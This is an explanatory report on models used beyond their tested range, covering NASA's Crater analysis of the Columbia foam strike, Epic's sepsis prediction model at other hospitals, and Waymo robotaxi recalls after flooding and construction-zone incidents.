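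p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_foam^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ_tile^(1/6))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the depth of penetration, in inches.
- L and d are the length and diameter of the piece of foam, in inches. For a block, the analysts used its thickness as d.
- ρ_foam and ρ_tile are the densities of the foam and the tile, in pounds per cubic inch.
- V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the tile, in inches per second.
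- V* is the value of V needed to break the tile's hard coating.
- S is the tile's compressive strength, in pounds per square inch.
- 0.0195 is a constant that engineers obtained from test results.

Boeing's briefing slides, by Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, give the inputs. At one location, the foam would have arrived at 720 feet per second and at an angle of 13 degrees to the surface. The part of that speed directed into the tile is 720 × sin 13°, or 162 feet per second, which is 1,944 inches per second. With L = 20, d = 6, foam and tile densities of 0.0014 and 0.0052, a strength of 53, and no allowance for the coating (V* = 0), the depth is

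0.0195 × 1.719 × 6 × 0.1696 × 155.7 / (2.698 × 0.4162) = 4.7 inches

This matches the figure on the slides. The tile at that location was at most 2.8 inches thick. The predicted depth exceeded the tile thickness at all five locations where the analysts assumed the standard lightweight tile. Taken literally, the results meant the foam could have exposed the aluminium underneath.

### How far outside the test data

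Engineers had checked Crater against tests with ice in 1978 and with foam in 1979 and 1999. They fired pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches, slightly more than a golf ball, at single tiles rather than at groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle. The Board reports that nobody tested larger pieces because people did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle. By the 1999 tests, there was evidence against that belief. In 1992, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches had come off the tank, and Columbia had landed with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history.

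The Board compared the validated range with the analysis of the 2003 strike, using its own best estimate of the foam's size:

| Input | Validated range | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter or thickness, d | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
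| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The debris was bigger than the largest test piece in every dimension, so its volume was 400 times as large, or 640 times on Boeing's largest estimate. Volume is not an input to the equation, so an analyst who checked only the inputs would have found most of them within the tested range and the thickness three times too large.

The Boeing engineer who ran the calculation had formal training in Crater but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing office, who had run or supervised these calculations until that month.

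### Why "conservative" did not carry over

The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers assessing the strike, did not accept the predicted depths. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted more damage than occurred in the small-scale tests. They also noted that it took no account of the stronger, denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam would have stopped at that layer.

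The first reason assumes that the formula errs in the same direction, and by enough, at every size. Boeing's own slides gave grounds for doubt. They attribute much of the overprediction to the tile's coating, since Crater had predicted damage in tests where the tile was unharmed. They also show that larger pieces break the coating at lower speeds:

| Volume of foam | Speed into the tile needed to break the coating | Basis |
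|---|---|---|
| 0.11 cubic inches | 542 feet per second | Test |
| 0.33 cubic inches | 375 feet per second | Test |
| 1 cubic inch | 267 feet per second | Test |
| 3 cubic inches | 208 feet per second | Test |
| 1,920 cubic inches | 33 feet per second | Estimate for flight |

In another of Boeing's calculations, the foam hit at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees, so its speed perpendicular to the tile was 125 feet per second. On these figures, a 3-cubic-inch piece would not have broken the tile's coating, and any formula that ignored the coating would have overpredicted the damage. The large piece would have needed only 33 feet per second to break the coating, and it would have hit at almost four times that speed. The coating therefore explains why Crater overpredicted damage in the tests, but it would have given Columbia little protection. The 33 feet per second is itself an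 extrapolation, but using it in the earlier example reduces the predicted depth only from 4.7 to about 4.1 inches, which is still more than the thickness of the tile.

The slides also compared Crater with the large strike of 1992. For the estimated speed and angle, Crater predicted a depth of 0.53 inches, and the actual depth was 0.5 inches. This match is weak evidence of accuracy, because increasing the estimated angle by two degrees would have tripled the predicted depth. But it does not support the idea that Crater greatly overpredicts damage from large pieces.

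A safety factor can also disappear gradually as debris size increases. If a piece of foam keeps its shape while its volume grows 640 times, each dimension grows by the cube root of 640, or 8.6. With V* at zero, Crater's predicted depth grows by the same factor. Suppose Crater predicts twice the true depth at 3 cubic inches, but the true depth grows with volume to the power 0.45 rather than one third. At 640 times the volume, the true depth would be 18.3 times its original value, while the prediction would be only 2 × 8.6 = 17.2 times that value, so Crater would predict too little damage. Between 1 and 3 cubic inches, the two growth factors differ by only 14%, which would be hard to detect in test results that Boeing described as varying widely.

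The denser layer was a better reason to expect less damage, because it was a real part of the tile that the formula omitted. But the Board found that the team had no theory or experiments to show that the layer would stop a piece this large. The Board also said that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated range. The engineers therefore could not rely on the predicted depth or justify a specific correction to it.

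### The leading edge

The front of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles, because this hard composite withstands higher temperatures. The analysts assessed these panels with a formula similar to Crater. Engineers had checked this formula in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, but nobody had test data for foam hitting a panel.

The panels were nominally 0.233 inches (6 mm) thick. At 720 feet per second, the formula predicted a depth of 0.23 inches at an impact angle of 15 degrees, 0.28 at 20 degrees and 0.33 at 25 degrees, so it predicted penetration above about 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced 15 scenarios. In one of them, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Interpolating between the predictions gives a depth of about 0.29 inches at that angle, a quarter more than the panel's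 thickness.

The team set this result aside on the qualitative grounds that foam is softer and less dense than ice, so a panel should withstand it at steeper angles. Parker and colleagues concluded that 21 degrees was not a problem and that any damage would be limited to the panel's coating. The Board reports that some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis of the leading edge.

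The argument accounted for the foam's material but not its size. The ice cylinders had a volume of about 2.3 cubic inches and would have weighed about 34 grams. The foam weighed about 760 grams, some 22 times as much, despite being far less dense. The argument may also have counted the low density twice. Boeing's slide lists the foam's density beside the debris dimensions for this calculation. If the formula used that density, as Crater does, the predicted depths already accounted for the difference between foam and ice.

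### What reached managers

Boeing's warning appeared at the bottom of a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The last main point was that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", with volumes of 1,920 cubic inches for the debris and 3 for the test piece. The final slide indicated that the shuttle would return safely even with significant tile damage, provided that an unfinished thermal analysis showed no problem. It did not mention the limits of the test data. The Board, quoted on the web page *PowerPoint*, commented that a senior manager could easily read the slide with the warning and not realize that it concerned a threat to life.

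The managers responsible for the flight did not see the slides at their meeting. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces part of the Board's report, describes how the team's warning failed to reach them on 24 January. At 7 a.m., the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than those in the model's database. An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing orally for the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham.

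He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. In the transcript, he does not mention that Crater's test data stopped at 3 cubic inches. He reported that the tile damage could be significant but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and that he saw no issue if the foam had hit the leading edge. Ham concluded that the damage would only require repairs after landing. The official minutes did not include the discussion.

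Like McCormack, the engineers had found no threat to the flight. But their conclusion depended on an extrapolation, and the managers heard it without that qualification. Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question about the analysis.

A photograph could have reduced the need for the formula. The team had asked for military images of the wing in orbit, but Ham ended the effort on 22 January after finding no official "requirement" for them. A manager told the team that NASA would seek images only if there was a mandatory need. The engineers couldn't show that the damage was dangerous without better information, which they wanted to get from the images. As before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

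### The test on panel 8

After the accident, investigators fired foam at full-size sections of the leading edge. Southwest Research Institute ran an independent analysis that helped set the test conditions, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003). The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported in June that in one test, a foam block travelling at 768 feet per second damaged a panel and moved it about a tenth of an inch.

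On 7 July, the investigators fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) block at 777 feet per second (237 metres per second) at panel 8, where they believed the foam had breached Columbia's wing. It punched a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) square. Graham Warwick reported in Flight International that the damage surprised the testers. The block struck with its flat side, whereas in the earlier test a corner had struck first and only cracked the panel. The two tests also used different panels, so the block's orientation may not explain the whole difference. But the speeds differed by only about 1%, so speed and mass alone did not predict the damage well.

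The July test showed that foam could break a leading-edge panel, but it did not reproduce the accident exactly. The investigators thought the hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, though still within the range that would have let in enough hot gas to destroy it. Panels vary widely in their resistance to impact, and the angle in the test was slightly steeper than the 21 degrees in Boeing's scenario. The test also did not validate the ice formula. The formula had correctly predicted penetration, but it calculated the depth of a crater and could not have predicted that a panel would shatter. The accident also doesn't show how accurate Crater's predictions for the tiles were, because the fatal damage was in the leading edge.

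### A tile model with a stated mass range

Boeing later developed a replacement for Crater, based on engineering principles and more than 800 foam impact tests. NASA Tech Briefs (2012) reports that users enter the foam's type, mass, speed and angle, the type of tile, and whether the tile has flown before. In less than a second, the model predicts whether the foam will damage the tile and, if so, the length and depth of the cavity, as well as its wall angles, which Crater did not predict.

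The stated range is 0.0002 to 0.4 pounds (0.09 to 181 grams). The largest piece in Crater's foam tests was 3 cubic inches, which would weigh about 0.004 pounds at the density of Columbia's foam. The upper limit is nearly 100 times that mass. Stating the range as a mass also makes an oversized piece easier to recognize than it was with Crater, where most of the inputs looked normal.

The foam that hit Columbia was about four times heavier than even this range's upper limit. The model also covers only tiles, not the leading edge. NASA tried to keep such large pieces from hitting the shuttle. Warwick reported in 2003 that NASA planned to redesign the tank, replacing some of the foam with heaters.

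## A sepsis warning model outside the hospitals where it was built

An engineer using the newer tile model can check whether a piece of foam's estimated mass falls within the model's stated range, but a hospital installing a program that predicts illness has no such number to check. The Epic Sepsis Model was built from the records of three American health systems, and hundreds of other hospitals then used it on their own patients.

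Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released its sepsis warning model in 2018. The model combines a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers a warning. At one hospital Aquino describes, a warning opens on the clinician's screen when the score reaches 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward.

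### What Michigan found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or periods not used to build it. Epic had built the model from 405,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, none of them at Michigan. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

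Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan press release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

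The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but clinicians' experience of the model does. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases in which the model raises an alert. Alert burden is the amount of work the alerts create, for example the number of patients staff must check to find one real case. With Michigan's threshold of 6, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
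|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model identified 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 22 of its 181 alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Choosing 181 patients at random would have found 12 of the 66, so the scores were better than chance. (Some totals differ by one because of rounding.)

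Doctors were already treating many of the 22. Only about five of every 1,000 stays had an alert from the model for a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 who triggered an alert.

### Four explanations for the gap

Michigan's patients may have been harder to assess than those in Epic's data. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses at once.

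Hospitals also keep records differently. A model can use a blood result only after someone has taken the sample and the laboratory has entered the value, and some hospitals do this faster than others. Comparing hospitals can't separate this explanation from the previous one, because both patients and records differ between hospitals. Researchers could separate them by rerunning the model on the same patients' records with the entries delayed, but none of the evaluations discussed here did this.

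The definition of sepsis differed too. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. Michigan's researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, by comparing the same patients' scores with three definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.85 under the CDC's. The definition alone therefore changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

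Finally, the model's scores may have risen because doctors already suspected sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 11:00. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor already suspected it. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan study, said Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

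Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

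| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model did no better than chance, so an alert at that stage was almost no help in identifying who would develop sepsis. About 5% of all the stays involved sepsis.

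Some of the last drop would occur with any model, because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians had already done.

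Timing is therefore the best-supported explanation. Moving the cut-off from discharge to the onset of sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.25 within a single hospital, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. This doesn't prove that timing produced the gap, since nobody in these studies reran Epic's original test, and the other three explanations may also have contributed. But the model could have failed at Michigan even if the patients had been identical to those in Epic's data. Epic had tested how well the scores matched sepsis that clinicians recognized, while hospitals wanted a warning before clinicians recognized it. That use was outside the tested envelope in every hospital, including the three where Epic built the model.

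### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals need to do first. It said the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

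A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more than the 44 cases in the table, and no threshold can change an AUC of 0.63. The threshold used was one that a Michigan hospital committee had chosen for real alerts, from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

The 183 patients are the five in every 1,000 described above. A hospital could reasonably decide that finding them is worth the staff time needed to check 38 patients for each one. Epic also said the model's purpose was to find patients who are hard to recognize. The 2024 study came closest to testing that purpose and produced the worst result. Singh said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

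### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest evaluation of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The team followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model first. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

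| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the clinician's first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, did worse than the new one at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike the old version, the new one kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted.

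The same score still means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis starts later in the stay. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. That removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's, partly because the hospitals run blood tests at different speeds.

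Alert burden at Michigan hardly changed. By these figures, 1,000 encounters would include 41 sepsis cases and produce about 190 alerts, 25 of them correct. The 2021 figures were 66 cases and 181 alerts, 22 of them correct. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included people who visited only the emergency department.

Clinicians at the four sites could see the new version's alerts, which complicates the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if a doctor orders both. The alerts could therefore have caused some of the patients they flagged to be counted as septic. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

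Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, their AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. It held up when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis. The lactate result matters because that test is often the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, as it was in 47% of cases in Kamran and colleagues' study.

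AUC also depends heavily on how researchers count scores. Most AUCs in this section use each patient's highest score, but a nurse looking at a score can't know whether a higher one will follow. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 when every score counts separately.

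### Did local retraining close the gap?

Hospitals that retrained the second version got about the accuracy Epic had advertised. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88, and they measured 0.89 themselves. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, three of the four sites reached at least 0.84, and the fourth, Michigan, came close.

Retraining may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time. Neither study tested the new version without retraining it. A hospital could measure the effect of retraining by running the new version with and without it on the same patients for a few months, with the alerts hidden from clinicians.

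Local validation lets a hospital choose its own threshold or decide not to use the model, but it doesn't improve the model itself. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

Better predictions may also fail to help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves survival. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff began to record milder cases once they were looking for sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

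### Why hospitals may not notice

When GE's compressors failed, the refrigerators stopped cooling. A sepsis model that has stopped working well still produces a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and no single score looks wrong. A patient who becomes septic that night can have the same score of 3 as one who goes home. Engineers call this silent degradation because performance gets worse while the system appears to run normally.

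Missing data can have the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues prepared the model for Boston, they replaced blank entries for oxygen supply with "room air", which is sensible because staff seldom record that a patient is breathing normally. But if a software update stopped the oxygen readings from reaching the model, it would score patients on oxygen as though they needed none, and the scores would probably still look plausible.

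A casual check can be reassuring. At Michigan, a manager who reviewed the charts of patients with sepsis would have found that the score crossed the threshold at some point in 79% of cases. The manager would have had to compare the time of each alert with the time of the first order to find that the score crossed it before treatment in 20%. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the first version gave a median warning of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

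Patients' outcomes don't reveal the problem quickly either, because doctors recognize most sepsis without help, and many patients the model misses still get treatment. A hospital has to check for the failure deliberately and keep checking as its patients and procedures change. Dutta and colleagues, for example, recalculated the AUC every week for almost six months and found no decline.

Even that check can miss errors, because Sepsis-3 requires both cultures and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats is recorded as not having it. If the model gave that patient a low score, the calculation would count the score as correct. To find such cases, doctors have to read a sample of charts, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

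## Waymo's driverless taxis on flooded roads

A driverless taxi stuck in floodwater is easier to notice than a failing sepsis model, which a hospital may have to review hundreds of charts to detect. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept an empty Waymo taxi into a creek. Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The car had detected the water and slowed down, but still drove into it.

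### Setting and extending an operational design domain

An automated driving system's design envelope is called its operational design domain. The term usually comes from SAE's standard J3016, which covers limits such as place, environment, time of day, and features of the road or traffic. A domain might include surface streets within a mapped boundary, day and night, in rain but not snow. A driverless taxi has to handle everything it meets inside that domain without a human driver. If the weather changes during a trip and the taxi is no longer within the domain, it has to stop somewhere safe.

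Waymo has expanded its operating domain to include more cities, road types and kinds of weather. A company can widen its domain on paper without testing anything, but it needs evidence about the added conditions to show that the wider domain is safe.

Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020 and had 13 operating areas by November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also enlarged the area where it permits Waymo's robotaxis, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The permitted area had previously covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north of the state and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south.

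Waymo added freeways to its service in 2025. Police1 reported that passengers could then ride 45 miles (72 km) from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport. Testing in bad weather can lag behind expansion to new roads and areas. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

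California requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to open a service. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the minimum for light vehicles as 50,000 miles at each stage. By the zero-failure formula, driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 miles, and only for the conditions in which the cars drove.

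A car that has driven through heavy rain on slow streets and at high speed on dry roads may never have encountered deep water on a fast road.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A flooded road can be dangerous for a driverless taxi even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Carmakers use two international standards that separate these kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, while ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers those that arise when a system works as built but its abilities fall short.

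The shortfall can be in the specification or the performance. The specification is insufficient if it requires a car to slow down for deep water when the car should stop. The performance is insufficient if the specification requires the car to stop but its sensors can't distinguish deep water from a wet road. "Triggering condition" is the standard's term for the circumstances that expose the shortfall, such as a storm that floods a fast road.

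ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, in which the car has braked well in tests | Deep water on a fast road, once a car has driven into it |
| Unknown | An odd road surface that nobody considered but the car handles well | A kind of flood that nobody considered and the car handles badly |

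Engineers can deal with a known hazardous situation by improving the system or by keeping it out of that situation. They look for unknown hazardous situations by varying simulated scenarios, driving in many places and studying incidents.

Engineers can never list the situations they don't know about, so they have to estimate the remaining risk from how rarely new ones turn up. That estimate depends on the conditions the cars have driven in. A year without new situations in Phoenix gives little reason to expect none in a city with frequent flash floods.

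### The recall after San Antonio

Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. On a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo said the defect was that, on higher-speed roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that might be impassable. It left the form's field for the cause blank.

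Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owns the vehicles, so it could apply the interim remedy to the whole fleet without contacting outside owners.

That remedy narrowed the operational design domain by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo reported no change to what a car would do on reaching the water. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it. News coverage up to 1 December mentions no final remedy.

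The new restriction resembles the declared operating limits that the Ariane inquiry recommended, although Waymo introduced it only after a failure. It is also harder to apply, because nobody knows months ahead when and where streets will flood, whereas Ariane's engineers could have calculated the rocket's velocity that far before launch.

### More flooding incidents

Waymo taxis drove into floodwater again a month later, in Atlanta. On 20 May, a weather station there recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). One taxi stalled with water up to its headlights. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another and filmed it driving into flooded streets several times before it left her stranded.

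The interim limits had not kept the cars off those streets. Waymo said an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of the company's own triggers took effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

Any restriction that depends on an alert has this weakness. If a street floods 20 minutes after rain starts and the alert comes at 30 minutes, cars can reach the water for at least 10 minutes. During that time, safety depends on how the car responds to water, which the interim remedy had not changed.

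Within days, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain but that it may pause them when the rain is intense or flash floods are possible (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo car caused a different problem by stopping in front of water spouting from manholes and blocking one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). At least one other car got stuck in a flooded lane nearby, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the San Francisco Chronicle. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet before it suspended service until the next morning.

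Stopping on Oak Street was the opposite error to driving into the creek. If engineers make a car stop more readily, it will enter deep water less often but block passable roads more often. Software that more accurately detects whether a road is passable could reduce both errors. The Oak Street incident doesn't show whether Waymo had changed its software since April, because the recall concerned only faster roads.

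Waymo stopped its cars before the next storms. It suspended service in the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of discussions with San Francisco's mayor. It did the same in Los Angeles on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026). Pausing service keeps the cars out of the water, but the company then learns nothing new about how they would handle it.

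### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction zones after the company added freeways to its domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its procedures for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

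In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

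In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November and noted that the new incidents came after the company's corrections. Waymo then stopped using freeways in the other states too. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

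Relying on a software fix also involves extrapolation. Engineers can replay the closures that caused the trouble and confirm that the new version avoids them, but the next closure may have different signs, cones or lanes. The November incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem completely, but how much it helped is unclear because Waymo has not said how many construction zones its cars passed correctly.

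Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

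### Extrapolation or a design choice

In some of these cases, the cars failed to detect a hazard. In others, they detected it and responded badly:

| Situation | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Cars did not recognize the signs | Drove into the construction zones |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Cars may not have recognized the zones | Drove in, possibly to avoid other hazards |
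| School buses | Cars stopped, or began to | Moved off before the bus had finished |
| Flooded road in San Antonio | Car detected water that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in |

The school bus case involved a deliberate design choice. When Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it cited features meant to keep its cars from delaying priority vehicles. A rule that is sensible in one situation can cause harm in another, as the shutdown rule did on Ariane 5.

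Something similar may have happened in San Antonio. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the car's response to water depended on the type of road. One possible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind. But this is an inference, since Waymo mentioned no such rule in its filing with NHTSA.

The word "potentially" in the filing suggests another explanation. The car had detected water but may not have been able to tell whether it could get through. A taxi that stopped at every puddle would be useless in the rain, so the software has to judge depth and current, or decide what to do when it can't. Waymo did not report how the software did this, or what depths, currents and speeds it had tested.

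Without that information, the San Antonio failure could have been either a design error inside the tested envelope or an extrapolation failure. It was a design error if Waymo had tested its cars in deep water on fast roads and accepted that they would slow and continue. It was an extrapolation failure if Waymo had tested only shallow water or slow streets and assumed that the same response would be good enough elsewhere. Waymo could settle the question by comparing its test records from before 20 April with the water depth, current and road speed that day.

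The filing shows that Waymo's operational design domain allowed its cars to drive in conditions they could not handle safely, whether or not anyone had tested them there. On the morning of 20 April, the domain included conditions that Waymo excluded later that day because of the risk of flooding.

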